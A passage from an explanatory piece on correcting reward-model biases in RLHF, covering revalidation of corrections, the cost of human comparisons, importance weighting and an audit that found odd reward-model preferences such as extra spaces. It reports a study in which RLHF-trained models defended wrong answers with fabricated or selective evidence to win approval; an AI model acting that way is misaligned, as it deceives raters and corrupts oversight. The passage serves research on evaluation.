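Developers could respond to all these problems by revalidating the feature on the trained policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can distinguish the four outcomes, provided the researcher has answers from policies trained with and without the correction, knows the true quality of those answers and measures the other biases. They recommend short training runs, or choosing the best of several answers, with at least two starting models. Researchers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality.

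Measuring true quality is the expensive part of these experiments. If raters compare answers from policies trained with and without a correction, about 2,200 comparisons are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the corrected policy's win rate from 50 to 47 per cent. Testing two starting models at three checkpoints each takes about 13,200 comparisons, and any later change to the reward model requires a new round.

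If people have already rated the original model's answers, researchers can skip some of this work by weighting each answer by exp(f/β) to imitate the trained policy. This works when the trained policy differs only slightly from the original model. With f = H + L and β = 0.5, however, most of the weight would fall on a few unusually long answers, and 10,000 rated answers would be about as informative as 130.

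Human ratings can also become less reliable under optimisation. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with fabricated or selective evidence, which raised human approval but barely improved correctness. Revalidation should therefore include questions whose answers people can check.

A training experiment, like a text edit, covers only the attributes that someone thought to test. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit that examined the reward model from their length experiment and found ten attributes that the reward model favoured and a judge model disfavoured. One was putting three spaces between words.
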